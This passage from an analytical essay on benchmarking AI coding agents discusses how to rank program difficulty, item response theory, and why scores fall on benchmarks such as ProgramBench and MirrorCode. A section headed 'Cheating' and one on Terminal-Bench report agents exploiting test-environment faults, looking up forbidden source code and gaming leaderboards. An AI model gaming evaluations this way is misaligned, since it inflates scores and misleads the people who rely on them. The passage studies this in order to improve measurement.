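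Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *EvoCode-Bench*, using 13 models on 26 projects of 5 to 15 rounds. When agents started from the reference program, their pass rate stayed between 52% and 57% from round three to round eight, so the requests were not getting harder. When they worked from their own code, their score fell from 46.7% in the first round to 21.3% in the fifth, even though a round counted as passed if any of four attempts succeeded.

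The benchmark ends an attempt at its first failure and counts all later rounds as failed, so the score can't rise within a project. The drop is therefore weaker evidence of decline than it looks. The third-round score was about 58% of the first-round score, and the fifth-round score was 79% of the third-round score, so failures became rarer as the projects grew. This is partly because only the better agents and easier projects were still going, but the figures still don't show agents' code becoming steadily harder to extend.

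A fairer test compares two programs that both work. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite functions removed from existing projects. They kept only the versions that passed the original tests, then gave agents the same follow-up task on the human code and on the agents' code. Agents usually did worse on the agents' code, by as much as 13.1 percentage points for GLM 4.7, though GPT-5 did about equally well on three of the four task sets. Standard complexity measures mostly failed to explain the difference. Small changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors explained more of it, so code can be harder to build on in ways that neither the tests nor an erosion score would reveal.

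*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, November 2026) is the most complete comparison so far and has the newest models. It uses 280 sequences of 20 consecutive changes from the histories of 140 Python projects. Ten models completed an average of 95% of the changes when they attempted each one separately, but only 51% of the sequences ended with every test passing, and only 39% did so without a failed change or a broken feature along the way. Most of that drop comes from compounding a 5% failure rate over 20 changes, since 0.95²⁰ is about 36%.

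Cuadron and Gupta then varied the existing code that a request built on. The table shows the percentage of the time that four of the models succeeded at the next request.

| Model | Developers' code | Own code, passing all tests | Own code, one earlier request failing | Own code, three or more failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 78.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.2 | 94.0 | 89.4 | 69.1 |
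| Kimi K3 | 95.1 | 94.6 | 87.1 | 79.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.6 | 91.3 | 84.2 | 66.5 |

Agents did almost as well on their own correct code as on the developers' code, averaging one percentage point worse. They did much worse when earlier mistakes had gone unnoticed, partly because mistakes tend to occur in difficult parts of a project, where the next request is also difficult. But when agents attempted the same requests starting from the developers' code, they failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often than right after their own mistakes. So a project's growth hurts agents mainly because they build on bugs they don't know about.

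Telling the agent that its work had failed, without saying how, and letting it try once more raised the share of completed sequences from 51% to 59%. After a successful repair, the next request was no more likely to fail than if the mistake had never happened. Changing the harness didn't help, unlike in Sobal and colleagues' study. The difference may arise because Cuadron and Gupta start a new conversation for every request, so the harness has no long session to manage.

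These results weaken the argument that agents' poor design decisions eventually make their later work harder, but they don't refute it. Cuadron and Gupta started from existing projects, half of which had fewer than about 425 lines of code when their first sequence began, and people had usually already chosen the basic structure. Orlanski and colleagues object to using human projects for this reason. To settle the question, agents would have to design a program themselves, correct every failure before moving on, and keep extending the program until it was large. At each stage, other agents would attempt the same request on a reference program. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) already has a working reference program for every stage, which is the most laborious part to prepare. If agents still did worse on their own code when it contained no known bugs, its structure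 would be the most likely cause.

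## What makes one program harder than another

The makers of a ladder must order its programs before any model attempts them, and the four approaches do this differently. MirrorCode groups programs by size, and METR ranks tasks by human working time. People who attempt a browser directly assume it is hard. People who design tests around growing projects expect later stages to be harder, but Shen and colleagues found that the later requests in their projects were no harder than the early ones.

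### Size, time and requirements

Lines of code are the easiest measure of difficulty to obtain, and in MirrorCode they predict it roughly. But some long programs, such as gotree and pkl, were manageable. According to Clark, agents struggled most with ruff, which finds faults in Python code and tidies its layout. They also did badly on giac_subset, a mathematics package, and mailauth, which checks whether an email came from its stated sender.

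These three programs are probably hard for reasons that a line count doesn't measure. The full version of ruff has hundreds of rules for finding faults, and its formatter must decide where to break the lines of any valid Python file. An agent has to reproduce all those small decisions. In algebra, the same answer can take several correct forms, such as *x*² − 1 and (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1), but MirrorCode accepts only the form that the original program prints, which depends on how that program simplifies expressions internally. Email authentication relies on cryptographic signatures, and the agents couldn't download a library to check them. One error in that calculation makes every valid signature look invalid, with little indication of where the error is.

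Line counts can also include code that the agent doesn't have to rebuild. MirrorCode's qsv_select only selects and reorders the columns of a table, but it is listed at 87,000 lines, more than pkl. The figure presumably covers the whole qsv toolkit, in which selecting columns is one command among many. Plotting success against size would therefore place this simple program near the top of the difficulty range. A better count would include only the lines of the reference program that run during the tests. Zhou and colleagues already trace which functions run during each test when they build FeatureBench tasks.

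The length of the agent's own program doesn't predict difficulty any better. In *E2E-SWE*, Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) had 13 models build 186 software projects in 11 programming languages from written specifications. The agents usually wrote much less code than the original developers, especially when the original was long. Each model's successes and failures were spread across programs of all sizes. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs of similar length, but Sonnet 5 solved 43.1% of the tasks and Opus 4.6 solved 22.6%.

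METR's human timings don't depend on the length of the code, but they become very rough for large programs. Epoch AI estimates that gotree would take a person 2 to 17 weeks, a range of more than three doublings. If each rung of a ladder doubled the human time, gotree could belong on any of about four rungs.

Another measure of difficulty is the number of requirements, which helps predict how often an agent will achieve a perfect score. But the count depends on how finely someone divides the work. The median project in *E2E-SWE* has about 7,400 lines and 38 hidden tests, while gotree has about twice as many lines and 2,001 tests. Each test in *E2E-SWE* covers a whole realistic use of the program, so the difference in test counts doesn't make gotree 50 times as hard. Requirement counts are therefore comparable only if the same people divide every program in the same way.

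### When one part affects another

A program is harder to build when more of its features affect each other. A program with *n* features has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of features, so 10 features make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950, though the features in most pairs never affect each other. In a note-taking application, a developer can change the search box without thinking about the login page, but far more of a browser's features interact.

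Some large-scale evidence suggests that scattered work is harder. In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) studied 45,769 tasks that involved repairing existing code. One agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B in the OpenHands harness, had attempted each task an average of about five times. It succeeded every time on half of the tasks and never on about a third. Al-Haque and Johnson then trained a statistical model to predict which tasks the agent would solve at least once, using only information available before it started.

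The predictions correctly ranked a task the agent solved as easier than one it didn't 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions based only on the correct repair were right 85% of the time, and those based only on the existing project, such as its number of files and folders, 84%. The strongest predictors were how many lines the repair deletes, how many separate places it changes and how far apart those places are. A repair that changes 40 lines in one place is therefore usually easier than one that changes 40 lines spread across a project.

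A ladder of new programs can't use these measures directly, since there is no existing code to repair. The results also come from a single agent, and Al-Haque and Johnson point out that an agent better at navigating code might have less trouble with large projects. But their finding supports the idea that difficulty depends on how many places in the code an agent must keep consistent, and a designer could estimate that number from a reference program.

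### Easy and hard parts of one application

Difficulty can vary considerably within one application, as it did in the copies of commercial products that Chauhan and colleagues at the company Mercor tested in August 2026. The table gives the share of tests passed in each category, across eight models and 12 products.

| Category | What the tests check | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | logging in and out | 79% |
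| Validation | rejecting malformed input | 63% |
| CRUD | creating, reading, updating and deleting records | 53% |
| Concurrency | two people or requests acting at once | 50% |
| Time logic | time zones, business hours, deadlines | 43% |
| User experience | finishing a job through the visible interface | 32% |

Time logic looks simple but is easy to get wrong. When the clocks go forward in spring, one hour doesn't exist. Of the 24 copies of Calendly, a site for booking meetings, 18 offered appointments during the missing hour, and 16 let two people book the same slot. An agent starting from an empty folder has to think of such cases itself, while an agent repairing an established product doesn't, because the product already contains code for them.

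The low score for user experience has a different cause in some products. GPT-5.5's copies of the sales tool HubSpot passed about 85% of the tests that sent requests straight to the server, but only about 14% of those carried out through the interface. The copies contained much of the product's logic, but the interface gave users no way to reach it.

The difficulty of a test category varies from program to program. Concurrency tests passed 91% of the time in copies of the design tool Figma but 8% of the time in copies of Shopify, where shoppers compete for limited stock. In copies of Notion, 75% of login tests passed but only 7% of CRUD tests. Notion lets users add fields of particular types, such as dates and lists of permitted options, to their records, and 23 of the 24 copies accepted values that didn't fit the field's type.

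Some of these differences may come from the tests, because the test writers chose how many awkward cases to include in each category. The eight models' overall scores also ranged from 27% to 74%. Even so, "CRUD application" is too vague for the lowest rung of a ladder. A notebook for one person belongs there, but a booking system for several people in different time zones probably belongs higher, even though both mostly store and display records.

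### Complete specifications and familiar programs

The same program can be easy or hard to build depending on how much the agent knows about it. For *E2E-SWE*, software engineers wrote the hidden tests first and then a specification that covered everything the tests check. Ding and colleagues ran the same 13 models on NL2Repo-Bench, an older benchmark that also asks for whole projects from a written description but grades them with the original projects' own tests. The models solved between 11.7% and 67.7% of the tasks in *E2E-SWE*. On NL2Repo-Bench, 11 of the 13 scored close to 10%, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 61.2% of the tasks in *E2E-SWE*.

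Ding and colleagues suggest that many NL2Repo-Bench tasks leave out requirements or have tests that are too strict. That seems likely, but the two benchmarks contain different projects, so the specifications may not account for the whole gap. A fairer comparison would test agents on the same program, once with a full specification and once with a shortened one.

An agent can get missing details from a reference program, but it must know what to look for. In MirrorCode, an agent that never tries a particular combination of options won't learn how the original program handles it. Ding and colleagues argue that finding out the requirements can be harder than implementing them. If so, part of the difficulty of reimplementing ruff may be discovering its rules.

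Al-Haque and Johnson found that the wording of a request, taken alone, ranked solved and unsolved tasks correctly only 60% of the time. This need not contradict the point above, because they measured features such as sentence structure and ambiguous pronouns, and a clearly written request can still omit something essential. Wording also mattered more for tasks of middling difficulty. It was among the five strongest influences on the prediction for 70% of those tasks, compared with 7% of the hardest ones.

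Familiarity might also make a program easier, since a model that has seen thousands of to-do list apps in training has less to work out. Researchers can measure direct copying more easily than familiarity. Ding and colleagues split each agent's code into overlapping runs of 12 tokens and calculated what share of them also appeared in the original project. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each had 24 to 30 projects in which that share exceeded half, while eight of the other models had none.

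The copying helped less than one might expect. Opus 5's solve rate was 9.6 percentage points higher on projects with heavy overlap than on its other projects. Opus 4.8's was 5.3 points higher, and Fable 5's was 0.6 points lower. Epoch AI also screened MirrorCode's programs for signs of memorisation. Agents rebuilt several programs without such signs and failed to rebuild some that had them.

Neither result rules out a large benefit from general familiarity, which may have helped the agent that built one-agent-one-browser. The upper rungs of a ladder with only famous types of program could therefore look easier than equally complex private software.

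### Inferring difficulty from results

Instead of choosing a measure in advance, researchers can let the results determine which tasks are hard. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, does this by giving each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty on the same scale. For AI models and programming tasks, the usual formula is:

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

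Here θ is the model's ability and *b* is the task's difficulty. When they are equal, the chance of success is 50%. The number *a* sets how sharply the task separates weaker models from stronger ones. Suppose model A has an ability of 0, model B has an ability of 1, and both attempt three tasks.

| Task | *b* | *a* | Model A's chance | Model B's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To-do list | −2 | 1 | 88% | 95% |
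| Booking site | 0.5 | 3 | 18% | 82% |
| Compiler | 3 | 1 | 5% | 12% |

The booking site is the most useful of the three tasks for telling which model is better, because the models' chances of success differ by 64 percentage points on it and by very little on the other two.

In practice, researchers know only which models passed which tasks, and they estimate the abilities and difficulties that make those results most likely. Suppose a third model solves the to-do list and fails the other two tasks. A model with A's ability would produce that pattern with a probability of 0.88 × 0.82 × 0.95, or about 69%. For a model with B's ability, the probability is 0.95 × 0.18 × 0.88, or about 15%. The new model's ability is therefore probably closer to A's. A computer estimates the abilities of all the models and the difficulties of all the tasks at once.

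METR's time-horizon curve has the same shape, but METR sets each task's difficulty by how long the task takes a human. The two methods seem to agree fairly well. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found a straight-line relationship between fitted difficulty and the logarithm of human time, although Fithian found that the relationship was flat between two and 30 minutes.

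*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies almost the same formula to whole benchmarks. It replaces the chance of success on a task with a model's average score on a benchmark, and uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. No model had taken every test, but many had taken several. For example, Epoch AI lists GPT-5 mini with 78% on a mock version of a school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems. Because the same model took both, the gap is evidence that the tests differ in difficulty. With enough such overlaps, researchers can compare two models that never took the same test.

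The calculation starts with every ability and difficulty at zero and adjusts them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The scores alone don't determine the scale, because adding 10 to every ability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, as would stretching the scale and flattening the slopes to match. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed one benchmark, a set of language puzzles called WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. These abilities also accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithms of METR's time horizons.

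The method works badly for tasks that no model can do. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models had scored well on them. A browser rung would have the same problem. With *a* = 1, a model of ability 1 has a 0.7% chance on a task of difficulty 6 and about a 0.01% chance on one of difficulty 10. Ten failed attempts are almost equally likely in both cases, so they can't show how far the browser is beyond the model's ability. The makers of a ladder would need another measure, such as the estimated time a human would need, to place the browser on it.

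### Whether this is circular

If a task counts as hard because models fail it, its difficulty can't explain why they fail. Sorting tasks by model results can also make pass rates appear to decline with difficulty when all the tasks are equally hard. If 16 models each attempt a large set of equally difficult applications once, with a 50% chance of success every time, some applications will get more passes than others by luck. Sorting the applications by passes into three equal groups would then give average pass rates of about 64%, 50% and 36%. Tran and colleagues' easy, medium and hard groups have the same weakness, although real differences in difficulty probably explain much of the very large drop across them.

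Researchers can avoid the false decline by sorting the tasks with one set of models and plotting the scores of another. In the imaginary example, the second set of models would score about 50% in all three groups. If their scores fell from group to group, the order of the tasks would reflect more than luck.

Ge and colleagues ran several tests of this kind on benchmarks of coding agents. In one, they hid the results of certain pairings of model and harness, and estimated each pairing's ability by adding the model's ability to the harness's. On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions ranked a success above a failure 93% of the time, compared with 95% when the calculation included the hidden results. But each model and each harness had appeared in other pairings, so the test doesn't show that the order of difficulty will hold for an entirely new model.

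Ge and colleagues also predicted the difficulty of hidden tasks, using each task's description, its tests, the existing code and the correct solution. For tasks from SWE-bench Verified, these predictions ranked successes above failures 84% of the time, compared with 72% when they used only each agent's average success rate. For a new benchmark, the best method reached only 70% on SWE-bench Pro and 74% on GSO, a test of making programs faster. Fitting the difficulties to the real results gave 91% on both. Ge and colleagues call predictions for a new benchmark "a coarse first estimate".

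This answers the strict form of the objection, because difficulty estimated without a task's results can still predict which agents will solve it. It doesn't show that a designer can order a whole ladder from descriptions alone. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) reports 94% for a formula that gives each task one difficulty value and each agent one ability value, but this was measured on the same results used to set those values. The 94% therefore shows that the formula fits the existing data well, but is weaker evidence about new tasks.

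### A booking site and a compiler on one scale

A single scale can't account for two models that each do better on a different kind of task, because the formula gives the model with the higher ability the better chance on every task, from the to-do list to the browser. In tests by Chauhan and colleagues, GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 78% to 71% on requests sent straight to the server, but Sol won by 78% to 67% on jobs carried out through the visible interface. A model's skill with buttons and menus would help with the booking site but not with the compiler, which has almost no visible interface.

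Across AI benchmarks in general, a single number accounts for scores surprisingly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula of Ho and colleagues explained 81% of the variation on average. The remaining errors followed a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while some Gemini models did the opposite. Epoch AI warns that its combined index may give a low score to a highly specialised model that is very capable in its own field.

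The makers of a ladder could test whether one difficulty scale suits all their programs by fitting one and checking where its predictions fail. If some models consistently do better than predicted on web applications and worse on compilers, the ladder needs two curves for each model, one for applications that people use through a screen and another for programs such as compilers and data tools. A browser requires both kinds of skill because it contains a JavaScript engine and must also respond correctly when someone clicks a button. A model could therefore build difficult programs of one kind and still fail to build a browser.

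## Whether falling scores come from the model or the test

If a model solves most programs on one rung of a ladder but few on the next, it may have reached its limit. But the larger programs may also have needed more money than the evaluators allowed, or their hidden tests may have checked behaviour that no agent could have known about. A disagreement between two benchmarks in spring 2026 shows how much such conditions can affect scores.

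In both MirrorCode and *ProgramBench*, agents rebuild existing programs that they can run but not read. *ProgramBench*, released in May, tested nine models on 200 programs, and no model fully solved any of them. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the nine, and in June Epoch AI reported that it had a solve rate of 56% on MirrorCode. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the programs, the tests or the working conditions.

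### Tests written by an agent

John Yang, Kilian Lieret and their colleagues make each *ProgramBench* task from an open-source project, which an agent compiles into a working program. The agent then writes tests by fuzzing, or running the program on many varied inputs to see what it does. If a command prints three lines and creates a file, the test requires the copy being tested to do the same. The agent can read the original code as it writes the tests. It tracks which lines of code its tests have run and writes more tests to reach the rest.

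The team discarded any test that the original program didn't pass every time or that a dummy program passed. This left 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program. In a sample of 100 projects, these tests ran 79.7% of the original code on average, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests.

The agent gets the program and its documentation, and may write its copy in any language. It has no internet access, never sees the tests, and has up to six hours and 1,000 steps. In May, Opus 4.7 passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs, and no other model did better.

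One of MirrorCode's developers found this hard to reconcile with their own early results, in which Opus 4.6 had rebuilt almost every program up to the size of gotree. The developer suspected that Yang's team had failed to elicit the agents' full ability, had set unfair or even impossible tasks, or both.

### Harder programs

The large programs in *ProgramBench*, such as FFmpeg, the database SQLite and the PHP interpreter, may make it harder, but they don't explain why agents also failed on all the small ones. The largest program has 2.7 million lines of code, but the median is 8,635 lines, about half the length of gotree, and the smallest has 212.

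How each team chose its programs may affect scores more than the programs' size does. MirrorCode has 25 programs, few enough for people to check each one closely, while *ProgramBench* required only that a project produce a standalone program and built most of each task automatically. Even a short program can be hard to copy if, for instance, its output depends on undocumented quirks.

Yang and colleagues found that the models broadly agreed on which programs were harder, and they think this reflects real differences in difficulty. It probably does in part, but a program with unfair tests would also appear hard for every model, so agreement between models doesn't show whether a program is hard or its tests are unfair.

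### Money, and knowing when to stop

The cost of running the agents differed greatly between the two benchmarks. Rebuilding gotree with Opus 4.7 cost $251, about 66 times the model's average cost per program on *ProgramBench*.

| Model | Average cost per program | Average calls to the model | Programs with at least 95% of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $3.81 | 93 | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $11.38 | 260 | 2.5% |
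| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $27.09 | 475 | 1.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $1.51 | 94 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | $0.33 | 16 | 0% |

In 98.1% of the runs, the agent submitted its program voluntarily, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the limits didn't artificially hold the models back. A longer time limit would have changed little for an agent that had already stopped, but stopping early doesn't mean that an agent had done all it could. GPT-5.4 typically wrote nearly all its code in one step, and in 39.5% of its runs it never changed an existing file. Only 207 of all 1,800 runs passed at least 75% of the tests, so most of the copies were far from complete.

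MirrorCode's visible tests give agents a much better reason to continue than *ProgramBench* does, because 40 failing tests, for example, show that the program isn't finished. In *ProgramBench*, an agent has to invent its own checks and compare its output with the original program's, so it will miss failures in cases it didn't think of.

Seeing some of the tests could make an agent much more likely to pass them all. As a rough example, suppose an agent that can't see any tests has a 99.5% chance of passing each of 770 independent tests. It would have about a 2% chance of passing them all. If it could see 66% of the tests, as in MirrorCode, and fix every failure they revealed, only the 262 hidden tests could still fail, and its chance of passing all 770 would rise to about 27%. The real chance would probably be higher, because fixing a visible failure often fixes hidden ones too.

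The models' settings may also have lowered the May scores, since Yang and colleagues used each company's defaults. Six days after publication, Lieret (2026) announced the first full solve, by GPT-5.5 at its "high" and "xhigh" reasoning settings. The program was cmatrix, a terminal animation and one of the easiest in the set. GPT-5.5 wasn't among the original nine models, so the success could have come from the newer model or the extra reasoning.

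Ding and colleagues separated the effects of the model and the test in *E2E-SWE* by running the same models at several effort settings. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both solved more projects at each step from "low" to "xhigh". At "max", Opus 4.8 used many more tokens than at "xhigh" but solved no more projects. Using too few tokens can therefore lower a score, but once using more stops helping, evaluators can reasonably look for another cause.

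### Requirements that nobody mentioned

*Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a critique of the benchmark, argues that it is impossible. The main example is seqtk, a tool for working with biological sequences. Its hidden tests use two commands that aren't mentioned in the documentation given to the agent rebuilding the program. The agent that wrote the tests could find the commands in the source code, but the rebuilding agent would have to guess their names.

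*ProgramBench* responds to this kind of objection by arguing that any behaviour a test expects is discoverable, because the agent could run the same command on the original program and see the result. Yang and colleagues also report that an audit of all 200 tasks found no test of an undocumented option or command. The seqtk example seems to contradict that audit, and access to the original program is little help to an agent that has no way of learning that a command exists.

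Yang makes a better argument about documented programs with many features. In an interview for Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026), Yang says that the benchmark tests curiosity as well as programming, and puts the question to the agent as "Did you probe enough?" FFmpeg, for instance, handles so many audio and video formats that an agent must experiment with many different files. People need the same skill when they take over a poorly documented system. But a low score could then mean either that the agent is bad at building large programs or that it built a good program from an incomplete list of requirements.

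Epoch AI says of its own tasks, "we know that there is enough information for the tasks to be fair." The results prove this for the 17 programs with at least one perfect run, but for the other eight the claim rests on the developers' checks.

Unfair tests lower the full-solve rate more on the upper rungs, because larger programs have more tests. If one test in 1,000 checks something that the agent can't find out, a program with 38 tests has about a 4% chance of containing such a test, and a program with 770 tests has about a 54% chance. Even a perfect agent would therefore fully solve larger programs less often.

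The estimate of one in 1,000 may be optimistic. Ding and colleagues cite an OpenAI audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models had repeatedly failed. The auditors found serious faults in the tests or the description in 59.4% of them, even though each task involved only a single repair. To remove such faults from *E2E-SWE*, Ding and colleagues had reviewing agents compare every test with the specification and then examine real failures. Claude Opus 5 then judged the failures in 744 attempts by four models. It attributed failures to the task in 29 attempts, and ignoring those failures would have added only 16 full solves. Ding and colleagues warn that this judge can mistake a model's error for a fault in the task, but even 29 is a small share of the attempts.

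*E2E-SWE*'s comparison with NL2Repo-Bench shows how faulty tests could distort a ladder ordered by size. NL2Repo-Bench's projects have a median length somewhere between 1,500 and 4,000 lines, compared with 7,360 in *E2E-SWE*, yet all 13 models scored lower on them. Someone who plotted both sets of scores on one curve would conclude that models get better as programs get larger.

Unfair tests can explain only part of the zeros in May. They may have prevented some full solves, but a few unguessable commands can't explain why so many copies failed more than a quarter of their tests. The more likely main cause is that agents stopped early because they had no visible tests for checking how much was missing.

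### Scores since May

Results from newer models have settled part of the argument. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists a score of 7.00%, with a margin of 1.81 points, which is consistent with fully solving 14 of the benchmark's 200 programs. A secondary site reports that in October Claude Opus 5.5 passed nearly all the tests on 70.5% of the programs. If that figure is right and uses the same 95% threshold, the best result has risen from 3% to 70.5% in five months.

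So most of the tasks were evidently not impossible in a broad sense. But the gap between 7% and 70.5% is large, even allowing for the different models, and unfair tests would have most of their effect there, by failing copies that are otherwise complete. In the interview, Yang guessed that it would take a year to a year and a half for a model to reach 80%, and expected the remaining fifth to take longer because it includes programs like FFmpeg.

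### Remembered code

Models may have memorized code from the open-source programs in both benchmarks. If a ladder's easier rungs used famous programs and its harder rungs used obscure ones, scores could fall because models had memorized less of the code rather than because the tasks were harder.

Ofir Press, another member of the *ProgramBench* team, disagrees that public code makes such scores invalid. Press (2026) argues that models don't memorise the answers, because scores start near 0%. This is a good argument against models reciting whole programs, but a weaker one against partial recall, which could help an agent choose a sensible structure or reproduce an error message without fully solving the task.

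Yang and colleagues tested for recall by making agents use a different programming language from the original. If agents were mainly copying remembered code, this should have lowered scores generally. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did noticeably worse, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2% and the other four models hardly changed. Agents chose Python in 51% of these runs, compared with 36% before, so the rule may have pushed some agents towards a language that suited them better. Recall could explain the drop for the two Opus models, but so could having to give up their preferred language.

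MirrorCode's use of Ada has the same problem, because a model has few Ada programs to copy but also little Ada code to learn the language from. To separate these effects, evaluators could ask the model to write a few invented programs in both Go and Ada. If it did equally well in both, a drop from Go to Ada on well-known programs would suggest that it had relied on memory.

Epoch AI concludes from its memorisation screen that recall didn't dominate MirrorCode's results, but it can't rule out that recall helped. Comparing the model's code with the original wouldn't settle this, because a model can reproduce an algorithm it has learned while changing the names and layout. Epoch AI also keeps three of the 25 programs private, which prevents AI developers from training on those tests, even by accident. But keeping a test private protects against remembered code only if the original program is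 unpublished too. A ladder's makers could guarantee that by commissioning a few new programs.

### Cheating

Cheating by an agent can make its score too high, and the evaluators' response to the cheating can make it too low. The clearest example is METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness, and the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts.

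| How METR counted detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which determine where a curve falls. Counting those attempts as failures understates an agent's limit if the agent cheats on tasks it could have finished honestly, but not if it cheats only on tasks it couldn't.

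Cheating is also hard to detect reliably. When Yang and colleagues gave agents internet access but told them not to cheat, a panel of nine AI judges flagged 36% of Sonnet 4.6's tasks and 21% of Opus 4.6's, mostly for looking up the source code. For the three models with the most flagged tasks, the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the tasks. In one case described by Snorkel AI, they split five to four over whether a ban on looking at GitHub also covered another site with the same code. The team decided to block the internet altogether, which makes the scores easier to trust but also takes away manuals and language references that a programmer would normally use.

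### The model and everything around it

On the growing servers of *StaminaBench*, the stronger models lasted up to six times as long in their best harness as in their worst. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that such differences undermine the usual reading of leaderboards, which credits a score to the model even though it also depends on the harness and environment. When the harnesses differ, they write, "comparing two such numbers is comparing two systems, not two models."

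Their main evidence comes from Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out on the command line. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, and 79.8% in one called ForgeCode, with seven other harnesses in between. This 22-point gap is as large as some differences between generations of models. But outside teams submitted the entries, and Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* reports several cases of cheating and of agents exploiting loopholes, most often by finding solutions on the internet. Some of the gap may therefore not reflect better harness design.

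The Center for AI Safety avoided that problem by running a smaller comparison itself. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives scores for three GPT-5.4 models on repairs to existing code, in both Terminus 2, which offers only a command line, and OpenAI's Codex.

| Model | Terminus 2 | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% |

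Switching the harness from Terminus 2 to Codex raised the full model's score by about four points and nano's by almost 15, which narrowed the gap between them from 13 points to less than three. Because the effect differed so much between models, no fixed correction for the harness would work for both. If a ladder's makers used only Terminus 2, they would conclude that the small models reach their limits much earlier than the large one, but much of that apparent difference would come from the harness.

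Gorinova and colleagues want leaderboards to record the exact model, harness, environment and task version. They also want each submission to include at least one comparison in which something other than the model changes. They accept that a single overall score reflects how people use these systems, since customers buy the whole system. A harness that fails on large programs is a real limitation if the ladder is meant to help customers, but a source of error if it is meant to track models.

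A score reported for one model can come partly from another. Anthropic's safety filters blocked some requests to Claude Fable 5 and passed others to the weaker Opus 4.8. A chart in *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* puts the rate of switches to Opus 4.8 at 100% for *ProgramBench*, presumably because rebuilding a program from its executable resembles a hacking technique. When the filters blocked a request, evaluators could count the task as a failure. A browser's security code might trigger similar filters, which would make the top rung of the ladder look harder than it is.

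### Finding the cause of a fall

A useful way to test why scores fall between two rungs is to change one condition on both and check whether the gap shrinks. Suppose an agent solves 80% of the tasks on one rung and 20% on the next. If ten times the budget raises these scores to 84% and 70%, the original budget caused most of the gap. If it raises them to 90% and 30%, the gap is still 60 points, even though both scores improved.

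| Possible cause | What to try on both rungs | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | ten times the tokens and a higher reasoning setting | the harder rung improves much more |
| Lack of feedback | visible tests that the agent can run as it works | agents work for longer and the gap narrows |
| Harness | a second, quite different harness | the fall moves to another rung |
| Unfair tests | a review of tests that every strong model fails | the agent had no way to learn what they require |
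| Memorisation | unpublished programs of similar size and kind | the famous programs score much higher |
| Cheating | METR's three ways of counting | the position of the fall depends on the method |

Evaluators also need to test a larger token budget and visible tests together. More tokens may not help an agent that has declared the task finished, and visible tests may do little for one that has too few tokens left to act on the results. If the gap remains after all of these changes, the model is the most likely cause.

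The review of unfair tests is the easiest place to start because it needs no new runs. A Stanford lab's *ProgramBench* dataset already has results for 12 models over 15 sets of runs, with complete records of what the agents did. If five strong models pass everything on a program except the same three tests, someone should read those tests before drawing conclusions about the models. If each model fails three tests that the others pass, those tests can evidently be passed, and the failures more likely come from the models.

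## What counts as success as programs grow

Even if every test is fair, counting a program as solved only when it passes all its tests can make an agent appear to get worse as programs grow, because there are more tests to pass. An agent with an independent 99.9% chance of passing each test will pass all 200 tests for one program 82% of the time, but all 2,000 tests for a larger one only 14% of the time.

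A benchmark can avoid this by accepting any program that passes at least 95% of its tests, as one of ProgramBench's two pass rates does. But a threshold also distorts the curve, in a different way. The table shows the chance of success for three imaginary agents, again assuming that tests pass or fail independently.

| Tests in the program | Full solve, agent passes 99.9% of tests | 95% threshold, agent passes 96% | 95% threshold, agent passes 94% |
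|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98% | 81% | 66% |
| 200 | 82% | 82% | 34% |
| 2,000 | 14% | 99% | 3% |

With only 20 tests, whether a program meets the threshold often depends on luck. With 2,000 tests luck evens out, so the agent at 96% nearly always succeeds and the agent at 94% nearly always fails. As programs grow, the first agent seems to improve and the second seems to get much worse, although neither changes. If an agent slipped from 96% on one rung of a ladder to 94% on the next, this rule could turn that small decline into a steep drop in its success rate.

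### Failures that come in groups

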